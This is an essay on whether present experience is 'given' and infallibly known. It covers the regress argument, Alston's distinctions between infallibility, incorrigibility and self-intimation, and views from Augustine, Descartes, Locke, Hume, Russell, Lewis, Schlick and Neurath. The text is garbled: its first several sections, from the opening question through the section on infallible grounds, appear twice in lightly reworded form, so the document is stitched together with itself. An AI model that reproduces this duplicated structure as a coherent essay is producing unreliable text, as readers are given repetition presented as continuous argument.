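# Experience as the Foundation of Knowledge, and the Problem of Infallible Access to One's Own States

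## What does it mean to say that experience is given?

Philosophers in a long tradition hold that a person's present experience is *given*. By this they mean that the person is directly aware of it, without working it out from anything else, and that it can support the rest of what they know while needing no support itself. Many of them add that nobody can be mistaken about what is given. The view belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what makes beliefs reasonable, but it also concerns minds, since it implies that they have an unusual kind of access to themselves.

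Suppose a person sees what looks like a red chair. They may be wrong about the chair. It could be white and lit by a red lamp, or the person could be dreaming. But they seem unable to be wrong that something looks red to them now. Descartes held that not even an all-powerful demon could deceive him about this sort of thing.

The *phenomenal character* of an experience is what it is like to have it, such as the way red looks or the way a pain feels. A person learns about it by *introspection*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states that no one else can use to learn about them. Someone who concludes that they are angry from seeing their own scowl in a mirror is not introspecting, because a bystander could learn of the anger in the same way. Philosophers disagree about what else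 introspection involves. Many add that it detects a state that already existed, while others think that some self-knowledge partly creates the state it is about.

The thought about the chair contains two claims that are easy to accept without noticing. The first is that the person knows directly that something looks red. The second is that everything else they know about the world rests on this knowledge.

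In *Varieties of Privileged Access*, Alston (1971) tests for directness by asking what justifies a belief. If someone believes that there was a fire in town last night because they read about it in the local paper, their justification consists of other things they know, namely that the paper carried the story and that it is reliable on local news. If they believe that they feel disturbed, there seems to be no other piece of knowledge they would need first. They would not know how to answer if asked for their evidence.

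Someone can accept that experience is given and still deny that other knowledge rests on it. How things look to one person at one moment gives little support to beliefs about the past or about physical objects such as furniture. Someone can also believe that knowledge has foundations other than experience. Leibniz's examples of what the mind sees at once were truths such as "white is not black", and the contemporary philosopher James Pryor counts "I have hands" as foundational, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalism* records. Directness also doesn't guarantee truth. On one common view of perception, a person who sees a fire in the grate knows about it directly, without inferring it from how things look, even though eyes can malfunction.

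### The regress argument

The standard argument that knowledge needs a foundation goes back to Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*. The version here, including the example of Fred, follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*.

1. Some beliefs get their justification from others. Someone believes that Fred will die soon because they believe that Fred has an untreatable cancer.
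2. A belief cannot pass on justification that it lacks. If the cancer is only a hunch, the belief that Fred will die soon has nothing going for it.
3. So the supporting belief needs justification too. If that comes from a further belief, the same demand applies there, and so on back.
4. Followed back far enough, the chain either stops, loops round to a belief that appeared earlier, or never ends.
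5. A loop is no help, because nobody can justify a claim with an argument that has the claim among its premises.
6. An endless chain is no help, because a finite mind cannot complete it.
7. So if anyone has any justified beliefs, some of these must be justified without depending on the justification of any other belief. These are *foundational beliefs*.

Some philosophers make the demand in step 2 stricter. If the evidence for Fred's early death is a short line on his palm, one must be sure about the line and also have a reason to think that palm lines are related to length of life. That reason would need its own support, and so would the belief that the support is good, so a person without foundations would face infinitely many endless chains instead of one. Many foundationalists think this asks too much of ordinary believers, and the argument works without the stricter demand.

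Opponents dispute steps 5 and 6. Infinitists such as Peter Klein point out that people plausibly have infinitely many justified beliefs (2 is greater than 1, 3 is greater than 1, and so on), so an endless supply of reasons is less absurd than it sounds. Coherentists deny that justification forms a chain. They hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with everything else the person believes, and that no belief has to come first. Laurence BonJour defended a version of coherentism in 1985, but ran into a difficulty that bears directly on introspection. To judge whether their beliefs cohere, a person must know what those beliefs are, and coherence cannot supply that knowledge. BonJour eventually decided that this problem was fatal to pure coherentism.

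Even if every step of the regress argument holds, its conclusion is conditional: if any belief is justified, there are foundational beliefs. A radical sceptic can accept this and infer that nobody is justified in believing anything. To conclude that foundations exist, one must add the premise that justification is possible, which nearly everyone will accept but the regress does not prove. Nor does the regress show that foundational beliefs are about experience or immune from error. A belief that stops the chain has to be justified in its own right, but this does not settle whether it could be false.

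Pryor thinks that examples make a better case for foundational beliefs than the regress argument does. When a person believes that they have a headache, or that they intend to get a glass of water, the justification doesn't seem to depend on any other belief. The examples are fairly persuasive evidence that some beliefs are foundational, but they leave open whether all other beliefs depend on them.

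### Four guarantees

"You can't be wrong about that" is a vague remark, and philosophers have meant at least four things by it.

| Term | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Infallible judgment | The person makes the judgment and it is false |
| Indubitable judgment | The person makes the judgment and doubts it |
| Incorrigible judgment | The person makes the judgment and someone else shows that it is false |
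| Self-intimating state | The person is in the state and does not believe that they are |

A belief can be infallible without being indubitable. Suppose someone correctly guesses that 1,000,003 is a prime number. Arithmetic could not have been otherwise, so the belief could not have been false, which makes it infallible on the usual definition. But it is not indubitable, because the guesser may still doubt it.

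Small children provide the opposite case. Alston remarks that they often cannot imagine their parents being mistaken, which does not make the parents right. He distinguishes three things "indubitable" might mean: that doubt is psychologically impossible, that the meanings of the words make talk of doubt senseless, or that there could never be any grounds for doubt. Only the third gives a person any advantage in reaching the truth. An inability to doubt may be only a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) adds that when a person has good reasons for not doubting, those reasons account for the certainty.

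A judgment can also be incorrigible and false. A. J. Ayer suggested that a person talking about their own present thoughts and feelings may not be infallible, but "still his word is sovereign": if others contradict him and he honestly stands his ground, they are never entitled to say that they were right. Suppose someone sincerely reports a mild pain when they actually have an itch. The report is false, but if Ayer is right, nobody is in a position to correct it.

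Self-intimation and infallibility are separate ideas. If pain is self-intimating, nobody ever has it without believing that they do. If people are infallible about pain, nobody ever believes they are in pain when they aren't. Paul Churchland imagines a spy whose captors press a hot iron briefly to his back nineteen times, then secretly use an ice cube the twentieth time. Churchland expects that the spy will believe, for a moment, that he is in pain. No one has run the experiment, and a defender of infallibility can reply that the spy's dread really did produce a flash of pain. But the story is coherent, which is enough to show that pain could be self-intimating even if people sometimes believed they were in pain when they weren't. Infallibility without self-intimation is also possible. In a well-known example of David Armstrong's, a truck driver "comes to" after miles of night driving with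 no awareness of having seen the road. He made no mistake about what he was seeing, because he had no beliefs about it.

To distinguish infallibility from self-intimation, Alston supposes that knowledge requires belief, justification and truth. If a person is infallible, having a belief guarantees that it is justified and true. If they are what he calls omniscient, the truth of a proposition guarantees that they believe it and are justified in believing it. Omniscience in this sense is self-intimation with "know" in place of "believe". He also describes a more modest privilege, *self-warrant*, in which having a belief guarantees that it is justified but not that it is true. Self-warrant would be enough to stop the regress.

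The word "incorrigible" needs care. In the sense above, which is Alston's, it means that no one else could show the judgment to be false. Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker, both writing in 1963, used it to mean infallible, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* warns, and Frank Jackson followed them ten years later. So when Armstrong attacks "incorrigible" self-knowledge and Jackson defends it, infallibility is what they are arguing about. (There are stray uses too. Thomas Nagel meant self-intimation by it, and some authors apply it to a belief that a person cannot give up, such as a mother's belief that her son is no murderer.)

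Claims of infallibility also need a limited scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes the case of Kate, whose therapist wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes the therapist, so she has a false belief about her own mind and also fails to notice that she trusts her mother. A defender of infallibility will reply that Kate relied on her therapist's word instead of introspecting. This reply is fair, but it restricts the claim to beliefs that people form by introspection. Most of the claim's remaining defenders restrict it further, to sensations and similar states, because it is hard to see how a sensation could differ from how it seems. Hardly anyone now holds that people are infallible about their jealousy or their motives.

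### Infallible beliefs and infallible grounds

The definition that let in the lucky guess about 1,000,003 comes from Keith Lehrer. A person S's belief that P is infallible if S's believing P entails P, where "entails" means that there is no possible situation in which S believes P and P is false. In symbols, with B for "S believes that" and the box for "necessarily":

□(B(P) → P)

This definition is too broad, because a necessary truth holds in every possible situation, including those in which somebody believes it. Any belief in a necessary truth therefore counts as infallible, whether it came from a proof, a coin toss or a misreading of the question. If infallibility in this sense made a belief foundational, a wild guess that a theorem is true would be part of the foundations of knowledge. The definition relates the belief to the fact but leaves out whether the person has any grasp of the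 fact.

The definition is more restrictive for truths that could have been otherwise, and very few beliefs in such truths are infallible. "I exist" is one of them, because although the person might never have been born, they cannot believe that they exist without existing. "I have a belief" and "someone has beliefs" also qualify. In each case, holding the belief is enough to make it true. "Something looks red to me" does not obviously have this feature. Ayer doubted that it could be infallible because, when a belief and the fact believed are separate states of affairs and neither contains the other, there is no contradiction in supposing that the belief occurs without the fact.

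The guarantee might also come from the grounds for the belief. A belief is *infallibly justified* if the person's ground for it entails that it is true. When a person in pain believes that they are in pain, their ground may be the pain itself, or their direct awareness of it, which philosophers since Bertrand Russell have called *acquaintance*. No one can be directly aware of a pain that is not there, so a belief with such a ground is infallibly justified, even if people can sometimes believe that they are in pain when they are not. Churchland's spy, on his twentieth turn, would believe that he was in pain but would lack this ground.

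This account fits the chair example better. The person thinks that the chair looks red *because* it looks red, and its looking red seems to be available to them as a reason. But necessary truths cause the same problem as before, since any ground entails them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on foundationalism sketches a repair, which it presents as only preliminary: the fact that supplies the ground must be part of the fact that makes the belief true. I think a practical difficulty is more serious. The guarantee protects only people who have the ground, and the spy, who lacked it, would have sworn that he had it.

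## What does it mean to say that experience is given?

A long tradition in philosophy holds that a person's present experience is *given*. This means that the person is aware of it directly, without inferring it from anything else, and that it can support the rest of what they know while needing no support itself. Many who hold this view add that nobody can be mistaken about what is given. The view belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what makes beliefs reasonable, but it also concerns minds, since it implies that they have an unusual kind of access to themselves.

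Suppose a person seems to see a red chair. They may be wrong about the chair, because it could be a white chair under a red lamp, or they could be dreaming and there is no chair. But they seem unable to be wrong that something looks red to them now. Descartes held that not even an all-powerful demon could deceive him about this sort of thing.

The *phenomenal character* of an experience is what it is like to have it, such as the way red looks or the way a pain feels. People learn about the phenomenal character of their own experiences by *introspection*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), this is a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states that is open to no one else. Someone who sees their own scowl in a mirror and concludes that they are angry is not introspecting, because a bystander could learn of the anger in the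 same way. Many philosophers would add that introspection detects a state that already existed, while others think that some self-knowledge partly creates the state it is about.

The thought about the chair contains two claims that are easy to accept without noticing. The first is that the person knows directly that something looks red. The second is that everything else they know about the world rests on this knowledge.

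Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, offers a usable test for directness, which is to ask what justifies the belief. Someone who believes there was a fire in town last night because they read about it in the local paper is justified by other things they know, namely that the paper carried the story and that it is reliable on local news. Someone who believes that they feel disturbed seems not to need any other knowledge first, and would not know how to answer if asked for their evidence.

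Someone can grant that experience is given and still deny that other knowledge rests on it. How things look to one person at one moment is a slim basis for beliefs about the past or about physical objects. Someone can also believe that knowledge has foundations other than experience. Leibniz gave truths such as "white is not black" as examples of what the mind sees at once, and the contemporary philosopher James Pryor counts "I have hands" as foundational, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalism*. Directness also doesn't guarantee truth. On one common view of perception, a person who sees a fire in the grate knows about it directly, without inferring it from how things look, yet eyes can malfunction.

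### The regress argument

The standard argument that knowledge needs a foundation goes back to Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*. The version here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, including its example of Fred.

1. Some beliefs get their justification from others. Someone believes that Fred will die soon because they believe that Fred has an untreatable cancer.
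2. A belief cannot pass on justification that it lacks. If the cancer is only a hunch, the belief that Fred will die soon has nothing going for it.
3. So the supporting belief needs justification too. If that comes from a further belief, the same demand applies there, and so on back.
4. Followed back far enough, the chain either stops, loops round to a belief that appeared earlier, or never ends.
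5. A loop is no help, because nobody can justify a claim with an argument that has the claim among its premises.
6. An endless chain is no help, because a finite mind cannot complete it.
7. So if anyone has any justified beliefs, some of these must be justified without depending on the justification of any other belief. These are *foundational beliefs*.

Some philosophers make the demand in step 2 stricter. If the evidence that Fred will die early is a short line on his palm, one must be sure about the line and also have a reason to think that palm lines are related to length of life. That reason would need its own support, and so would the belief that the support is good, so a person without foundations would face infinitely many endless chains instead of one. Many foundationalists think that this asks too much of ordinary believers, and the argument works without it.

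Opponents dispute steps 5 and 6. Infinitists such as Peter Klein point out that people plausibly have infinitely many justified beliefs (2 is greater than 1, 3 is greater than 1, and so on), so an endless supply of reasons is less absurd than it sounds. Coherentists deny that justification runs in a chain. They hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with everything else the person believes, and that no belief has to come first. Laurence BonJour defended a view of this kind in 1985 but ran into a difficulty involving introspection. To judge whether their beliefs cohere, a person must know what those beliefs are, and coherence cannot supply that knowledge. BonJour eventually decided that this problem was fatal to pure coherentism.

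Even if every step of the regress argument holds, it shows only that if justification is possible, there are foundational beliefs. A sufficiently radical sceptic can accept the whole argument and infer that nobody is justified in believing anything. To conclude that foundations exist, one must also assume that justification is possible, which nearly everyone will accept but the regress does not prove. The argument requires a belief that stops the chain to be justified in its own right, but it does not show that such a belief is about experience or immune from error.

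Pryor thinks that examples support the existence of foundational beliefs better than the regress argument does. When a person believes that they have a headache, or that they intend to get a glass of water, the justification doesn't seem to depend on any other belief. These examples are fairly persuasive evidence that some beliefs are foundational, but they leave open whether all other beliefs depend on those.

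### Four guarantees

"You can't be wrong about that" is a vague remark, and philosophers have meant at least four things by it.

| Term | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Infallible judgment | The person makes the judgment and it is false |
| Indubitable judgment | The person makes the judgment and doubts it |
| Incorrigible judgment | The person makes the judgment and someone else shows that it is false |
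| Self-intimating state | The person is in the state and does not believe that they are |

A belief can be infallible without being indubitable. Suppose someone guesses, correctly, that 1,000,003 is a prime number. Arithmetic could not have been otherwise, so the belief could not have been false, which makes it infallible on the usual definition. But the guesser may still doubt it.

Alston remarks that small children are often unable to imagine that their parents are mistaken, but this does not make the parents right. He distinguishes three things that "indubitable" might mean: that doubt is psychologically impossible, that the meanings of the words make talk of doubt senseless, or that there could never be any grounds for doubt. Only the third gives a person any advantage in getting at the truth. An inability to doubt may be only a weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's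 *Certainty* (2008), when a person has good reasons for not doubting, those reasons account for the certainty and the inability adds nothing.

A judgment can also be incorrigible and false. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer suggested that a person may not be infallible about their own present thoughts and feelings, but "still his word is sovereign": if he honestly stands his ground, others who contradict him are never entitled to say that they were right. If Ayer is correct, and someone sincerely reports a mild pain when they have an itch, the report is false but nobody is in a position to correct it.

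The philosopher Paul Churchland's imaginary spy, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, helps separate self-intimation from infallibility. The spy's captors press a hot iron briefly to his back nineteen times, and the twentieth time they secretly use an ice cube. Churchland expects that the spy will believe, for a moment, that he is in pain. A defender of infallibility can reply that the spy's dread really did produce a flash of pain. But the story is coherent, and that is enough to show that pain could be self-intimating without beliefs about it being infallible. Nobody would ever be in pain without believing it, but someone could still believe they were in pain when they weren't. Infallibility without self-intimation is possible too. In an example of David Armstrong's, a truck driver "comes to" after a long stretch of night driving with no awareness of what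 he has been doing. He made no mistake about what he was seeing, because he had no beliefs about it.

Alston distinguishes infallibility from self-intimation on the assumption that knowledge requires a belief, its justification and its truth. If a person is infallible, having the belief guarantees that it is justified and true. If a person is what he calls omniscient, which is self-intimation with "know" in place of "believe", the truth of a proposition guarantees that the person believes it with justification. He also describes a more modest privilege, *self-warrant*, in which having the belief guarantees that it is justified but not that it is true. Self-warrant would be enough to stop the regress.

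The word "incorrigible" needs care. In the sense above, which is Alston's, it means that no one else could show the judgment to be false. Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker, both writing in 1963, used it to mean infallible, and so did Frank Jackson ten years later. When Armstrong attacks "incorrigible" self-knowledge and Jackson defends it, infallibility is what they are arguing about. (There are stray uses too. Thomas Nagel meant self-intimation by it, and some authors apply it to a belief that a person cannot give up, such as a mother's belief that her son is no murderer.)

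Claims of infallibility also need a limited scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes Kate, who believes, on her therapist's word, that she distrusts her mother. The therapist is wrong, so Kate has a false belief about her own mind and has also failed to notice her trust in her mother. A defender of infallibility can fairly answer that Kate did not form her belief by introspection. The claim worth discussing therefore covers only beliefs that people form that way. Jackson narrows it further, to sensations and the like, where it is hard to see how the way a thing seems could differ from the way it is. Hardly anyone now holds that people are infallible about their jealousy or their motives.

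### Infallible beliefs and infallible grounds

The definition on which the lucky guess about 1,000,003 counts as infallible comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A person S's belief that P is infallible if S's believing P entails P, where "entails" means that there is no possible situation in which S believes P and P is false. In symbols, with B for "S believes that" and the box for "necessarily":

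□(B(P) → P)

But a necessary truth holds in every possible situation, so any belief in one is infallible by this definition, whether it came from a proof, a coin toss or a misreading of the question. If infallibility in this sense made a belief foundational, a wild guess at a theorem would be part of the foundations of knowledge. The definition doesn't require the person to have any grasp of the fact.

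Very few beliefs about truths that could have been otherwise are infallible. One is "I exist". A person might never have existed, but they cannot believe that they exist without existing. "I have a belief" and "someone has beliefs" are also infallible. In all three cases, holding the belief is enough to make it true. "Something looks red to me" does not appear to have this feature. Ayer argued that if a belief and the fact believed are entirely different states of affairs, and the fact does not include the belief, there is no contradiction in supposing that the belief occurs without the fact.

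The guarantee might instead come from the grounds for the belief. A belief is *infallibly justified* if the person's ground for it entails that it is true. Suppose a person in pain believes that they are in pain, and their ground is the pain itself or their direct awareness of it, which philosophers since Bertrand Russell have called *acquaintance*. Because no one can be directly aware of a pain that is not there, the belief is infallibly justified, even if people can sometimes believe that they are in pain when they are not. Churchland's spy, on his twentieth turn, would believe that he was in pain but would lack this ground.

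This handles the case of the chair better. The person thinks that it looks red *because* it looks red, and its looking red seems to be directly available as a reason. But necessary truths cause the same trouble as before, since any ground entails them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on foundationalism proposes, as a preliminary repair, that the fact that supplies the ground must be part of the fact that makes the belief true. A more practical difficulty is that the guarantee covers only people who have the ground, and someone can be sure of having it and be wrong, as the spy was.

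Most foundationalists today allow that a foundational belief can be false. For example, a person might be justified in believing that they are experiencing one shade of red when the shade is slightly different. Anyone who holds that foundational beliefs cannot be false has to explain what guarantees their truth. Alston declined to rely on the explanation that people are, in his phrase, "right up next to" their own mental states, with nothing in between that could go wrong. Almost nothing was known in 1971 about what causes beliefs about one's own mind, so nobody could say what lay in between.

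A thermometer can give a false reading because the reading and the temperature are separate things, and the link between them can fail. In a brain or a computer, the state and the judgment about it would each have to be somewhere among the parts. How could those parts be arranged so that the brain or computer could not make the judgment unless it was true?

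## Why did philosophers rest knowledge on experience?

The search for judgments that cannot be false began as a reply to sceptics. In the early fifth century, Augustine argued in *The City of God* against the Academics, sceptics from the school Plato had founded, who responded to any claim to knowledge by asking "What if you are mistaken?" He answered that if he was mistaken, he existed, because someone who does not exist cannot be mistaken.

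In *On the Trinity*, Augustine applied a similar answer to harder cases. An oar looks broken where it enters the water, and a tower seems to move when people sail past it. What dreamers and mad people see is exactly like what sane people see when awake. None of this casts doubt on "I know I am alive", since dreamers and mad people are alive too.

Augustine worried that certainties of this kind were "pretty few", and he proposed a way to get more. Whoever knows that he is alive also knows that he knows it, and so on without end, so he knows infinitely many things. This is not much help, because all of them are about one man's being alive. But Augustine didn't need many certainties, since he never meant to build the rest of knowledge on them. He thought it absurd to deny that people learn about the earth through their senses, or that they know from other people's reports that there is an ocean.

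Some twelve hundred years later, Descartes (1641), in *Meditations*, did mean to build. He had held so many false opinions since childhood that he decided to demolish the whole structure and start again from the bottom, rejecting anything he could find a reason to doubt. His senses had sometimes misled him about small or distant things. They seemed safe on the fact that he was sitting by the fire in a winter gown, except that he had dreamed this while lying undressed in bed. Arithmetic is the same in dreams, but an all-powerful God could make him go wrong whenever he added two and three. So he imagined an evil spirit that devoted all its power to deceiving him, and asked what was left. His answer was close to Augustine's. The spirit could never make him nothing while he thought he was something, so "I am, I exist" is true whenever he says it or thinks it. Philosophers call this argument the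 *cogito*, from the Latin for "I think". (Antoine Arnauld, one of his first critics, found it remarkable that Descartes had based his system on Augustine's doctrine. Paul Spade's *Some Passages from Augustine* calls Descartes's response "rather limp".)

Knowing that he existed did not tell Descartes much, so he went on to ask what he was. He decided that he was a thing that thinks, and he counted doubting, wishing, imagining and sensing as thinking. Sensing seems out of place, because it needs a body and he was supposing that he had none. If he was asleep, he was not seeing a light or hearing a noise. But he certainly *seemed* to see and hear, and this, he wrote, "cannot be false".

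With this step Descartes added all of sensory experience to what is certain. His argument for this was weaker than the one for his own existence, because believing that one seems to see a light does not obviously make the belief true. He relied instead on the claim that seeming to see is a kind of thinking and inseparable from him, which is a substantial claim about what experience is. He was more cautious in a passage from his *Principles* (1644), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*. He allows there that people can perceive their sensations clearly if they judge no more than the perception strictly contains, but adds that this is "a very difficult rule to observe".

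Descartes tried to get from his sensations to the world by arguing that a perfect God exists and would not let him go wrong about what he perceives clearly and distinctly. Arnauld objected that Descartes already had to trust his clear perceptions to prove that God exists. A reader who rejected the proof but kept the rest of Descartes's view was left certain about their own mind, with no way to reason from it to the world.

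### Experience as raw material

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke compared the mind at birth to white paper and argued that all its ideas come from experience. In his view, sensation supplies ideas such as yellow and cold, while reflection, in which the mind notices its own workings, supplies ideas such as doubting and willing. People make all their other ideas out of these.

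David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) divides the contents of the mind into *impressions*, which are sensations and feelings as they occur, and *ideas*, which are the fainter copies that people use in thinking. Hume challenged anyone who doubted this to produce a simple idea that did not copy an impression, and pointed out that people born blind have no idea of colour. He admitted one exception, which was that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade.

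So far this is a theory of where thoughts come from. Strawson (2021), in *The mechanism—the secret—of the given*, separates it from the further claim that all knowledge of the world is built up from sensory contents. One could believe that the idea of gold comes from sensation and still deny that the belief "this ring is gold" rests on premises about sensations. Locke and Hume moved from the first claim to the second by assuming that nothing is ever present to the mind except its own perceptions. Hume argued that when a person walks away from a table, what they see gets smaller but the table does not, so only an image of the table was present to their mind. If he was right, people can base their beliefs about the table only on their perceptions. Hume also held that perceptions must be exactly as they appear.

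Locke saw that this made it hard to know whether ideas match things. His answer, in a passage Strawson quotes, is that simple ideas such as whiteness are the natural products of things outside us, which God has fitted to our needs, and that this match is "sufficient for real knowledge". But this answer assumes that things outside us produce our ideas, which is what the doubter questions. Hume thought the doubt had no answer. Whether objects cause perceptions is a question of fact, and we settle questions about causes by observing the cause and the effect together. We can't do that here, because we only ever observe the perceptions.

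In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Franz Brentano gave a more careful account of why people should be safe from error about their own minds. He distinguished *inner perception* from inner observation. A man who tries to observe his own anger finds it already cooling, but while he is angry he perceives the anger in passing. Brentano held that this awareness cannot be mistaken because it belongs to the same mental act as the anger, just as hearing a sound and being aware of hearing it are one act.

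His student Edmund Husserl thought this treated too many perceptions as secure. People perceive a pain as boring into a tooth, even though the tooth may be healthy. In *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), Husserl held that a perception is secure only if its object is really contained in it and the person attributes nothing further to the object.

### Russell's table

Hume's argument about the table is one of a family that philosophers call the *argument from illusion*. The best-known version is in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Russell believed that his table was the same brown all over, but the parts that reflected the light looked white, and when he moved, different parts looked white. Two people looking at the table at the same time never see quite the same arrangement of colours. The argument runs roughly as follows.

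1. The table looks different colours from different places, although it has not changed.
2. Nothing singles out one of these colours as the real one.
3. So the colour that a person immediately sees is not a property that the table has in itself.
4. But the person does see something that has that colour.
5. So what they immediately see is not the table.

Russell used the term *sense-data* for what people immediately sense, such as colours, sounds and hardnesses. He held that they infer the table, if there is one, from these.

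Step 2 is doubtful. Russell himself said that "the colour of the table" ordinarily means the colour it seems to have to a normal observer in the usual light. He refused to give that colour priority because that would be "favouritism", but it is not obvious what is wrong with favouring good conditions for seeing. Step 4 is a bigger problem. If a table looks white, it doesn't follow that anything is white. In *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962), J. L. Austin imagined a church camouflaged as a barn. Someone looking at it sees a church that looks like a barn, and we needn't suppose they also see an immaterial barn. A foundationalist can give up sense-data and still rest knowledge on experience. Chisholm, the leading foundationalist of the next generation, rested empirical knowledge on beliefs about how things appear, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*.

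Russell also thought that Descartes claimed too much when he said "I think, therefore I am". When Russell looked at his table, he could be immediately certain only that "a brown colour is being seen". Something must be seeing it, but that something might last only an instant and have no connection with whatever had the next experience.

Russell's theory of how people get from sense-data to everything else depends on a distinction he draws in the chapter *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*. Acquaintance with a thing does not require knowing any truths about it. Russell was acquainted with the brown colour in front of him, but he knew the table only by *description*, as "the physical object which causes such-and-such sense-data". If Bismarck was acquainted with himself, he could make judgments directly about himself. His friends knew him as the person whose mind was connected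 with certain sights and sounds, and most people know him only as the first Chancellor of the German Empire. Even that description depends on acquaintance, usually with words they have heard or read.

Russell thought that understanding also depends on acquaintance. He held that a person can understand a proposition only if they are acquainted with everything it consists of, since otherwise they would not know what they were talking about. If people were acquainted only with sense-data, they could not know that there had ever been a past. Russell therefore held that they are also acquainted with things they remember, their own thoughts and feelings, general qualities such as whiteness, and probably the self, but not with physical objects or other people's minds.

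Acquaintance with a colour is neither true nor false, because it is not a judgment. Russell said that he knew a shade "perfectly and completely" when he saw it, and that describing it as brown or rather dark did not make him know the colour itself any better. But reasoning needs premises such as "this is brown", and a colour cannot be a premise. Russell was much less confident about such statements, and warned near the beginning of *The Problems of Philosophy* that any statement of what immediate experience makes people know is "very likely to be wrong".

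The American philosopher C. I. Lewis separated experience from description in his definition of the given. In *Mind and the World-Order* (1929) he considers the fountain pen in his hand. He can think of it as a pen, a cylinder or a poor buy, depending on what interests him, and a baby would not think of it in any of these ways. The given is the part of the experience that no such change of interest can create or alter, and it has a specific sensory or feeling quality. But any description of it adds an interpretation, so Lewis concluded that the given is in a sense ineffable. His test is also hard to apply. When a drawing that looked like a duck suddenly looks like a rabbit, it isn't obvious whether its appearance has changed or only the interpretation. Lewis still insisted on the given, partly because he thought that nothing could be even probable unless something was certain.

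### The dispute in Vienna

In the early 1930s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists led by Moritz Schlick, turned the problem of foundations into one about *protocol sentences*, the records of observation from which science is supposed to start. The New World Encyclopedia's *Protocol Sentences* reports that Rudolf Carnap at first held that these sentences describe only what is directly given and so need no further justification.

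Otto Neurath rejected this. He argued in *Protocol Sentences* (1932) that no one can start science from conclusively established sentences: "We are like sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea". His own model of a protocol sentence named the observer and the times, such as Otto recording at 3:17 that at 3:16 he said to himself that at 3:15 he perceived a table in the room. Because this is a claim about a man called Otto, other people can reject it if they decide that he was dreaming or lying. Carnap replied in *On Protocol Sentences* (1932), where he called the question of protocol sentences the core problem of the logic of science. He came to think that which sentences to treat as protocols was a matter for decision.

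Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, agreed with Neurath that written records can be wrong. An investigator who notes that a pointer stands at 10.5 saw two black lines coincide. He may have described this wrongly, or the printer may have made a mistake. Even the assumption that the ink on a page does not rearrange itself into new sentences is a hypothesis. But Schlick thought that Neurath's view left people with only other sentences to test sentences against. A consistent fairy story would then be as true as a chemistry textbook. If the story conflicted with someone's observations, its author could demand that they change the observations.

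Schlick answered that the textbook's sentences have a different origin. They go back to *Konstatierungen*, or "affirmations", which are judgments such as "here now blue" that a person makes while having the experience. To understand one, the person must attend to what "here" and "now" pick out, and in doing so they find out whether the affirmation is true. Hung explains in *Remarks on affirmations (konstatierungen)* that Schlick considered affirmations the only statements about matters of fact that are not hypotheses.

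But nobody can preserve an affirmation in writing, because "here now blue" on paper no longer picks out a place or a time. If Schlick replaces it with "Schlick saw blue at noon on Tuesday", he has written a protocol sentence, and all of Neurath's doubts apply to it. Schlick therefore hesitated to call affirmations the basis of knowledge, even though he thought knowledge originates in them. Their main role comes at the end of an inquiry, when a scientist checks a prediction by looking and finds that it has come true.

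Schlick said he could test a statement in his guidebook by standing in front of a cathedral and counting the spires. According to *Hidden Agendas*, Carnap, Neurath and their colleague Carl Hempel allegedly saw "detestable metaphysics" in this comparison of a sentence with a building. Schlick was surely right that one should count the spires. But his fairy story shows only that observation must limit what people accept, and observation can do that without being certain. Scientists who give great weight to fresh observation reports, but let anyone withdraw a report for good reason, will also reject the fairy story.

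### Building upwards

Suppose a person does have some beliefs about their present experience that are certain. To know about physical objects, they must get from "something looks brown and oblong" to "there is a table", but they cannot deduce the second from the first. As Russell admits, there is no contradiction in supposing that the whole of life is a dream, so every belief about how things look could be true even if there were no tables.

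In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), Lewis held that a belief about a physical object implies endless predictions about experience, of the form "if I do this, then that will appear". A person can then test the belief by checking the predictions. Chisholm objected in 1948 that such beliefs do not imply any predictions of this kind. If "this is red" entails "it will look red when I look at it", it must still do so when one adds the premise "I will look in a light that makes red things look some other colour". But both premises can be true, and then the thing will not look red, so the entailment fails. One could add that the conditions must be normal, but normal conditions involve lamps and eyes, which are physical objects, so the prediction would no longer be about experience alone. Lewis replied that he had predicted only that an experience is probable, and that a further premise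 can lower a probability without contradiction. If so, the predictions can support a belief about a physical object but cannot prove it.

Russell appealed to simplicity to argue from experience to real objects. Suppose he sees a cat in one corner of a room and later in another. The simple explanation is that a real cat walked across. If the cat were only patches of colour, it would not have existed while he was looking away, and it would be odd for it to grow hungry during that time. A deceiving demon could produce the same patches by imitating a cat, but it would need a complete plan of the cat's behaviour, so this explanation is no simpler.

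This is a reasonable argument, but it needs the premise that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, which nobody learns from looking at colours. Russell also concluded only that people can know how physical objects are arranged, not what they are like in themselves. For example, people can know that the earth, moon and sun are in a straight line during an eclipse without knowing what a physical straight line is in itself.

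Knowledge of the past is hard to base on experience because present experience lasts only a moment. Russell treated memory as direct awareness of past things, but people misremember, so it lacks the certainty he claimed for a colour someone is seeing now. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) he pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, with people who "remembered" an unreal past. Nobody can rule this out by checking one memory against another, since all the memories would be equally false. Arguments that take time to work through also depend on memory, because by the time a person reaches the conclusion, their premise about what they were experiencing is about the past.

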